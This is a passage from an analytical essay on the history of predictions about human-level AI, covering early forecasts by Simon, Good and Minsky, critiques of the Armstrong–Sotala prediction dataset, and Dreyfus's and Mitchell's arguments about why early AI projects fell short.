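The chess prediction was specific and missed badly, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the speech. Timothy Taylor, rereading the speech in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), is struck by how much Simon and Newell expected within about ten years. They set that deadline for chess and music, but gave none for their general claim that machines would handle the full range of human problems. About 25 years after the speech, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum used the general claim as his only example of the field's boasting in a review for The New York Review of Books. It was a reasonable choice, because Simon and Newell said that machines that think, learn and create already existed in the year they began the General Problem Solver.

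In 1960, Simon made his best-known prediction, that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, though the prediction looks like a forecast of AGI by 1980 when read alone. He points out that in the next sentence Simon listed jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage. These included manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

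Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, applies even when machines are better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clear 3 cubic meters of rubble, while a worker can process 5 invoices or clear 2 cubic meters. In the time the machine takes to clear one cubic meter, it could have processed about 33 invoices, while the worker could have processed only 2.5. The owner therefore gets the most done by giving the machine the invoices and the worker the rubble.

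Simon wrote that machines would be "technologically" capable of any human work, but that "economically" people would still have jobs. The passage on comparative advantage shows that readers are wrong to think he predicted mass unemployment by 1980, but it hardly weakens his claim about what machines would be able to do. Muehlhauser's doubt is reasonable to the extent that Simon was writing about jobs in organizations and never mentioned a machine with a general mind. On the plainest reading, though, Simon's forecast was wrong, because in 1980 no machine could do most of the work that people did.

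### I. J. Good's changing dates

The British mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good was more careful. He gave dates with ranges or probabilities and revised them, so his forecasts are easier to check than Simon's. Muehlhauser found four forecasts by Good.

| Year | What Good expected | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
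| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, followed by an explosive advance in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The date Good gave in 1959 applied only if people built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought likely. In 1962 he argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the cost, and then, for a little more, one with the potential of the baby Isaac Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars) and thought he might be wrong by a factor of ten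 either way.

The difficult step was building the lizard, and the argument includes no method for doing so. Good's guess at the date therefore rested mostly on intuition, even though the cost figure looks precise.

In the eight years between 1962 and 1970, his central date moved 16 years later. He might have been responding sensibly to slow progress, or the date might have kept moving indefinitely, and two forecasts are too few to tell the difference. The 1965 forecast is hard to call wrong on its own, because someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance should expect it not to happen 40 percent of the time. The ranges are clearer evidence of error, since the 1959 range ended in 1989 and the 1970 range ended in 2004, and both were too narrow.

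### Minsky in his own words

In 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. His claim was mild, because he wrote "may" and allowed a lifetime for it to come true.

At a panel discussion the same year, McCarthy said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic almost three million times faster than the 704. He also said he would bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy had already told Pierce that his picture of computing was "almost completely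 false", and Pierce had replied that he was not at all converted. Muehlhauser uses the exchange to show that the optimists did not persuade everybody, even in person.

In 1967, Minsky stopped hedging. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some point between 1992 and 1997, but no such machine existed by then. This is the clearest case of overconfidence among the early texts, because Minsky was writing about intelligence in general, he gave an approximate date, he attached no conditions, and nobody disputes that the words are his.

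### The quotation in Life magazine

In November 1970, Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this timetable a little wishful, and many said "give us 15 years".

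Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky objected as soon as he saw Darrach's article. One describes a long rebuttal, and the other describes a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said Darrach had made up the quotation.

A denial from the person embarrassed by a quotation is weak evidence by itself, but the rest of the article gives good reason to distrust the quotation. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with suitable equipment the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, gathering rocks and laying planks across crevices. According to one of the histories, the real robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

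Darrach also described walking beside Shakey as it rolled along a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into several rooms, found a block on a platform, and pushed a ramp into place to reach it. Shakey had used a ramp to push a block off a platform, and the laboratory had photographs of this from October 1969. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that his team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also complained of direct quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context".

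Some details in the article fit poorly with the famous timetable. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. It would have been strange, though possible, for a researcher at that stage to believe that a machine would be reading Shakespeare by 1978.

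Nobody can now settle what Minsky said. Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal and asked whether anyone still had a copy. Minsky's later account of his views is also doubtful. In the 1997 interview, he said he had shared McCarthy's "realism", the view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and the range does not match Minsky's confidence in 1967. Minsky may have said something optimistic to Darrach that Darrach exaggerated, or he may have been joking.

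The quotation should therefore not count as a dated forecast by Minsky. Omitting it weakens the argument only slightly, because his 1967 prediction supports the same point and was also wrong. The omission does make the optimism look less absurd, since "within a generation" is much longer than three to eight years.

Many people still repeat the quotation from the *Life* article. Armstrong and colleagues, who are otherwise careful about original texts, cite the article in their introduction as an example of a claim that AI was "just around the corner", but do not mention Minsky's denial. *Marvin Minsky*, an online list of failed predictions by Boys Who Cried AI, includes it as a failed forecast for 1978. *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net* repeats the quotation and misnames the robot Shakey as "Shakey the Dog". All of these go back to one unreliable article, so the repetition adds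 no evidence that Minsky made the prediction.

### More cautious forecasts

In 1960, the year of Simon's prediction, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider published a widely read paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He expected people and computers to work as partners, with people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that thought machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military importance until 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

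Licklider and Simon both discussed what machines would be able to do by 1980. Simon thought they would be able to do any human work. The Air Force group thought they would only be starting to do a significant amount of one kind of thinking, and Licklider accepted that even this might take centuries.

McCarthy gave a similarly wide range of five to 500 years. He told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Muehlhauser found no earlier version of this remark, but McCarthy was already using the range at the end of 1972, while arguing for continued DARPA funding. He said then that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems, so nobody could say how many strokes of genius they would take.

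McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years was honest but of little use for planning. If he considered success equally likely in every year of that range, the chance of it coming within 30 years was about 5 percent. If he considered it equally likely in each doubling of the wait (from 5 years to 10, from 10 to 20, and so on), the chance was about 39 percent. He did not say which he meant. He may have been much more optimistic earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

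The only early survey of the field dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the subject. They estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

- 27 percent said within 20 years, which meant by 1992.
- 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022.
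- 42 percent said in more than 50 years.

(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Nearly three-quarters of these researchers therefore expected a longer wait than Simon had in 1960, and the largest group expected more than half a century. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts who choose to publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field, and they cite this survey as a single piece of evidence. Muehlhauser suspects something similar about the 1950s and 1960s. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level machines, and researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was one of the doubters.

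The survey cannot show how hopeful the field was in 1960, because some of these researchers may have changed their minds by 1972, after machine translation lost its funding and the General Problem Solver failed to get beyond small puzzles. The survey also did not record how confident they were.

### When the promises about general AI stopped

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate some of its best-known examples. He finds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term, partly because the earlier optimism had plainly failed. One history he quotes describes older researchers who realized during the 1970s that their schedule had been far too fast.

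The boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems. The historian Daniel Crevier recalled hearing then that broad AI might be many years away, while programs that captured one specialist's judgment seemed close. In 1984 even Minsky argued in Fortune, with Roger Schank, that the new systems mostly used programming techniques about 20 years old, which cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would need new breakthroughs. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on extrapolating the growth of computing power.

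The evidence on the 1980s is mixed, as Muehlhauser says. Weizenbaum reviewed a book about Japan's Fifth Generation project whose jacket advertised machines that could "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and understand speech. A customer might well have taken that for general intelligence, but the jacket gave no date for a machine that could do everything a person can.

Some leading researchers promised general AI, or came close to promising it, for about 15 years, not fifty. In the 1980s many people promised too much again, but mostly about useful products for narrow tasks. Premise 2 therefore holds for the first period, but in later decades there was much less overconfidence about AGI to discount.

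The early forecasts are also less independent than they may appear. Simon and Newell wrote together, Minsky and McCarthy had organized the Dartmouth workshop together, and Minsky cited Simon's agreement in 1961. If shared assumptions led them to the same mistake, their failed forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. On this evidence, a forecaster should discount a confident date from a few famous researchers more heavily than the typical answer in a broad survey, although the evidence for trusting surveys so far comes from only 67 people in 1972.

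## What collections of past predictions show

The forecasts of Simon, Minsky and Good are well known partly because they failed, so they may not be typical. Finding out what people usually predict requires a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 predicted when AGI would arrive.

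Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed those 95 predictions. They concluded that experts disagree widely about when general AI will arrive, that their predictions look just like those of non-experts, and that both look just like predictions that have already failed. Experts do disagree widely, but the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and the comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw.

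### Turning forecasts into dates

Some forecasters gave a range, some a probability, and some a phrase like "during this century". Armstrong read extracts from the sources and used a few rules to reduce each forecast to the single year in which the forecaster seemed to expect human-level AI.

- For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year.
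- For a group of experts he used the median expert's answer.
- If the forecast was for something short of AGI or far beyond it, and gave no other date, he left the date alone. The database had about as many forecasts of one sort as of the other.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" still needed a judgment call. If someone wrote that in 2000, the predicted date would be 2015 (the midpoint) if they meant a range, or 2030 if they meant an end date. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noted a similar problem when it reanalyzed the same database in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably do not disagree by 50 years, but Armstrong's method can put their predictions that far apart.

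Recording a prediction as a single year also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Good's "more probable than not" and Minsky's firm conviction would both be reduced to dates. The database can therefore show when people expected AGI, but it is poor evidence for or against premise 2, that they were overconfident.

### The spread of dates

The predicted dates in the database often differ by fifty years, and seven fall after 2100. Excluding those seven, Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that the dates had a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lie from their average) of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Some of this spread arises because the predictions were made at different times. A person writing in 1960 and a person writing in 2010 who both expect a 20-year wait will name dates 50 years apart. But most of the forecasts come from the last two decades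 of the period, so this explains only part of the spread.

The spread limits how accurate these forecasters can be as a group, whenever AGI arrives:

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average forecast − true date)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) will be at least 26 years. It will be 26 years if the average forecast is exactly right, and about 28 if the average is ten years too early. This is the most useful result in the data because it doesn't require deciding who is an expert or waiting for AGI to arrive.

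### Twenty years ahead, or just before death

Many of the predictions also put AGI about 20 years away. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). They called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. One popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem important now, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career or after it.

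Another suggestion is that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who had collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers. She reportedly found that each person's predicted date was the year they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

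Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that forecasters predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and only 12 of the dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts checked whether older forecasters expected much shorter waits, as they should if people fitted AGI into their own lifetimes. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is close to zero. The idea may still hold for predictions about copying minds, since copying might save a person's life fairly directly and AGI by itself would not.

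### The fifteen failures

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without AGI. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each prediction was made and its predicted date. The pattern was much like that of the other predictions, so they inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AGI, one expecting it in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six predictions have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions are. Short predictions fail sooner, so they should be overrepresented among failures even if forecasters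 never change their habits.

In Armstrong and Sotala's graphs, the failed predictions look like the whole set. If that resemblance is real, recent forecasters have probably been predicting long waits less often than earlier ones did. The resemblance is evidence that forecasters' habits changed, although Armstrong and Sotala took it as evidence that they had not. The evidence is weak either way, because 15 cases are very few to compare by eye.

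AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that the share expecting AGI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. So Armstrong and Sotala may have been right that recent forecasters resemble older ones. The exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which all predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is 1 in 64. This fits the early optimism of Simon and Minsky.

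### Why experts should find this hard

Even before looking at any forecasts of AGI, there are reasons to expect them to be poor. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed the features of a task that make expert judgment good or bad, and Armstrong and Sotala used his list to assess how well anyone could be expected to predict when AGI will arrive. The last column of the table applies each feature to that task.

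| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when | Dating AGI |
|---|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing | Bad: methods and machines keep changing |
| they judge things | they judge behavior | Unclear |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree about it | Bad: they disagree about what AGI is |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable | Bad |
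| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | Good |
| the task repeats | the task is unique | Bad: AGI can arrive for the first time only once |
| they find out how they did | they do not find out | Bad: the answer may take decades |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is available | Mostly bad |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot | Depends on the forecaster |
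| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare | Mostly bad |

Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature of AI prediction that clearly favors forecasters, which is that people expect some errors. They considered feedback one of the most important features. A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain can check the forecast the next day, and can learn from more than 3,600 forecasts in ten years. Someone who always predicts that AGI is 20 years away can check only two forecasts in a 40-year career. Years of work on AI may teach a researcher a great deal about programs without improving their predictions of when AGI will arrive.

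Forecasters can improve their predictions somewhat by splitting the problem into parts or by publishing interim predictions that come due sooner. They can also write down their criteria as a simple formula and use it to make the prediction, which often works better than asking the expert directly. A few forecasters in the database did such things, but Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many did not, and some openly based their forecasts on their feelings.

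Shanteau's list is about experts in general. It is a good reason to distrust a confident date for AGI, but it does not measure how badly AI researchers predict, or whether they predict worse than other people.

### The spreadsheet error

Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala did not have the evidence they thought they had on that last question. She noticed that their public database had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did record how each person had arrived at a date, under eight headings such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". There were 62 predictions under "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the study, which left 33 for the supposed non-experts.

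"Expert authority" appears to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether it came from an expert relying on intuition or an outsider relying on what experts had said. The analysis put experts who gave an argument or a model under another heading, and so counted them as non-experts. It therefore classed Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, as non-experts, and Brad Darrach, a Life journalist, as an expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others were in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them.

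Sotala accepted the correction in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data to mean one thing, but the analysis treated it as another because of a misunderstanding. He was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He also argued that the experts' wide disagreement, the many past failures, and the psychology of expertise still supported their broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AGI will arrive.

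Sotala was right that much of the study survives. Neither the overall spread of dates nor the test of the Maes–Garreau law depends on the faulty label. The cluster also remains when the two groups are combined, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) putting AGI 16 to 25 years ahead. Past failures are weaker support than he suggests, because without a count of how many came from experts, the 15 failures cannot show how well experts do. The comparison between experts and non-experts has to be discarded. Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in their 2014 paper, two years before the correction, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so anyone who reads only that paper will get the mistaken finding.

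Correct labels would not have settled the question either, because Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates people gave, not their reasons. They acknowledged that two groups can give similar dates even when one has much better reasons.

AI Impacts had instead sorted the forecasters into four groups by apparent field of work. After Grace found the error, Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group had looked. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

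| Group | Expected AGI in 10 to 25 years | Expected a wait of over 75 years | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The median prediction from 13 AGI researchers put AGI 18 years sooner than the median from 16 other AI researchers. These groups are tiny, and the other two, futurists and everyone else, had only 6 people each. AGI researchers may know more, or they may have gone into the work because they already thought AGI was near. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favors the second explanation and treats the gap of roughly two decades as about the largest the bias could be. The data can't show which explanation is right.

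### A narrow sample

The collection of 95 predictions contains fewer than 95 independent opinions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not really about general AI. It then added a few predictions that the collectors had missed, for a total of 65.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser put the remaining "other" forecasts at 29, which would bring the total to 75. The correct figure is probably 19, because the three named groups add up to 46, which is 71 percent of 65 and matches his statement that they make up about 70 percent. The current copy of his study, Coefficient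 Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, still gives 29.

Kruel interviewed people from varied fields, including a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist. The futurists were more alike, and people who discuss the future with each other for years are likely to predict similar dates. The collectors also worked for MIRI, which had ties to both groups. One of its founders was active on the mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website it had created. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with other contacts, such as in machine learning, might have found a rather different set of forecasts.

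Forecasts of a distant AGI are also harder to find. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates this with ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AGI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, so a collector who reads all ten books will find only early dates.

The original database had a similar bias toward early predictions. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The database included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and omitted Kapor's. It also listed several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out the people who chose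 the other two answers.

Surveys should suffer less from this, because people answer them whether or not they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and interview sets with public statements by similar people. Three gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. The difference seems to be about a decade or less. Respondents to Donald Michie's 1972 survey were also much less optimistic than the people who made the six early predictions.

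### Always twenty years away

The cluster in the database seems to support the common joke that AGI has been 20 years away for decades. The same record can appear without any forecaster postponing a date, so it doesn't establish that forecasters keep doing so.

Reporters' choice of which forecasts to cover can make AGI seem always 20 years away, even if no researcher changes their mind. For example, five researchers might expect AGI in 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060, and each might make the news only once, 20 years before their date, because reporters ignore anything further off. If AGI actually arrives in 2040, the researchers' errors range from 20 years early to 20 years late and average zero. But a critic looking back from 2035 would find forecasts from 2000, 2010, 2020 and 2030 that all said "20 years", see that the two already due had failed, and could conclude that the field had learned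 nothing.

A single forecaster can also have a good reason to keep saying "20 years." Suppose someone is sure that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then about 50 percent, and after ten years without AGI, the chance for the next 20 years is still about 50 percent. Few people could be that sure of the yearly chance, and someone who is unsure should lower it as the failures add up. Still, AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed, so a constant predicted wait is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

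Testing whether forecasters postpone their predicted dates would require following the same people for decades. The database allows that for very few people, and although Good moved his dates later, he gave too few of them to settle the question.

### What a published date is worth

Suppose an AI researcher announces that AGI will arrive in 2045. The gap between statements and surveys is a reason to move that date up to a decade later, or more if the researcher works on AGI and optimists really did select themselves into that field. Both corrections are rough and smaller than the 26-year spread. Armstrong and Sotala sensibly concluded from that spread that we should be much less certain about any date, but they did not recommend a later one.

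The data do not support stronger claims, such as that experts know no more than anyone else or that forecasts of AGI always fail. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed. At least half were 2030 or later, so nobody could yet judge the accuracy of those forecasts. Large surveys are better evidence of what researchers currently expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues.

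## Why the projects failed: a hard problem or weak machines

Premise 3 is that the failures had a common cause, the difficulty of general intelligence. The main rival explanation is that the computers were too weak. A program that fails on a machine with nine kilobytes of memory may rest on a bad idea, or on a good idea that needs a million times more memory. How much weight the failures deserve, now that researchers have plenty of computing power, depends on which explanation is right.

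### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early argument that the problem was hard. He found much the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation. Researchers succeeded early on simple tasks, made large claims, and then met unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition had also stalled, but without any easy early success.

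In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a program that played chess. A ten-year-old beginner beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine had done so by 1963. Machines for reading print had a similar history. In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimate was five more years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, a translation researcher at Harvard, expected that for the foreseeable future these devices would handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

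Dreyfus thought researchers mistook early success on a simplified problem for a first step toward solving the full one, a mistake the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the *first-step fallacy*. The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2012 restatement, which describes a belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Anyone who believes this will count every improvement as progress, however trivial. By 2012 Dreyfus also saw no reason to think AI was possible at all, and if it is impossible, no improvement can be progress toward it.

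An argument that commits the fallacy is invalid, but its conclusion may still be true. Climbing trees and launching small rockets both gain height, but only the rockets eventually led to the moon. To tell which kind of progress a field is making, one needs some reason to expect that its method will stop working, and Dreyfus offered one.

### Context and ambiguity

He argued that people process information in three ways that digital computers could not copy.

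- *Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things at the edge of attention. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts working through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Chess programs could only count out.
- *Telling the essential from the accidental* is what people do when they see what a problem is really about. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning program for logic problems, but first they sorted its twelve rules into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought that this sorting was the intelligent part, and people had done it.
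- *Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to settle a meaning only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test.

Dreyfus took his best example from Bar-Hillel. A boy named John finds his toy box, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could store that fact, but the next sentence would need a different one. Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was in effect infinite, and called giving a translation program a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that even if somebody compiled the encyclopedia, no machine could search it for every ambiguous word.

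He made the same point about betting on horses. A program could use each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than the average gambler. But a race may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A program would never finish if it checked everything that might matter, but if it leaves things out, it will sometimes miss the decisive fact.

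Ambiguity could also trap a program in a circle. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. If a program must determine the exact meaning of each word before it can interpret the others, it can never begin.

### Skills that people do not notice

Able researchers missed these obstacles partly because people are poor judges of which tasks are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this, now called *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution, which has had about a billion years to refine the parts of the brain that handle sensing and moving. Deliberate reasoning is much newer and depends on those older parts. People notice the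 effort of solving an equation but not the work their brains do when they see or walk.

Symbolic AI concentrated on the part of cognition that people notice. Herbert Simon, whom Mitchell quotes, claimed that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognize your mother, but that kind of recognition turned out to be one of the hard problems.

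Mitchell, a computer scientist, blames the field's repeated overconfidence on four fallacies.

1. *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* This is the first-step fallacy.
2. *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* Moravec's paradox contradicts this.
3. *Wishful mnemonics.* Drew McDermott coined the phrase in 1976 for programmers who label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same problem in tests named after the skill they are supposed to measure. A system can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.
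4. *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and so doubts that matching the brain's computing power would be enough.

Wishful names, one of the four fallacies, would mislead researchers about an easy problem as well as a hard one, so they help explain the missed forecasts without showing that general intelligence is difficult. The second fallacy bears directly on difficulty. The argument that the fourth is a fallacy is the least secure, because evidence that human thought depends on a body does not show that all thought must. Language models have no bodies, yet they have learned to do many things that people once learned only by living among other people.

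Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks common sense has been the main obstacle. Expert systems broke down in unfamiliar cases because the specialists who supplied the rules relied on everyday knowledge they never thought to mention. Common sense also includes using such knowledge to predict what will happen next. Infants start making these predictions about objects, causes and other people before they can talk. When Mitchell wrote in 2021, nobody knew how to give a machine these abilities. The slow progress of Cyc fits Bar-Hillel's warning about encyclopedias.

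### Shannon's doubts

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had raised some of the same doubts as Dreyfus and was harder to dismiss as an outsider. In remarks reprinted by Muehlhauser, Shannon told a panel in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success". Computers, he said, were good at long numerical calculations but clumsy at pattern recognition, judgment and insight.

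Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate any other machine, including the brain if the brain is a machine. But this requires an exact description of the other machine, and nobody could give one for the brain. Even with a description, the imitation might run very slowly. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation needed a new type of computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Its function would be spread over many components, none with a simple job of its own, as seems to be the case in the brain, which can keep working when a few parts are damaged.

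He also thought that the hardware to build such a machine would probably be available if someone worked out the theory in the next few years. So in 1961, one of the best-informed people in the field expected theory to be a bigger obstacle than hardware.

Shannon was less skeptical than this suggests. Mitchell quotes him as saying, also in 1961, that he confidently expected something not too far from the robot of science fiction to emerge from the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. He doubted the existing machines but was hopeful about the next ones. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within 10 or 20 years from programs that used rules of thumb, but little that was spectacular from simulated networks of neurons, which then had at most a few thousand units. He was right about the networks in that period, but much larger networks of this kind eventually handled patterns and vague similarities.

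### How Dreyfus's claims fared

Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of the AI of his time were largely correct, and for the right reasons, as do Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues find this awkward, because by every ordinary test of expertise the Dartmouth group should have been the better forecasters. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus's report persuasive in 1965, but he cannot know, because he read it with fifty years of hindsight.

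In his report, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how far digital computers could go in each, so his claims are easier to check than most philosophy.

| Area | His examples | His expectation | Later systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word dictionaries | Success | Success, mostly before he wrote |
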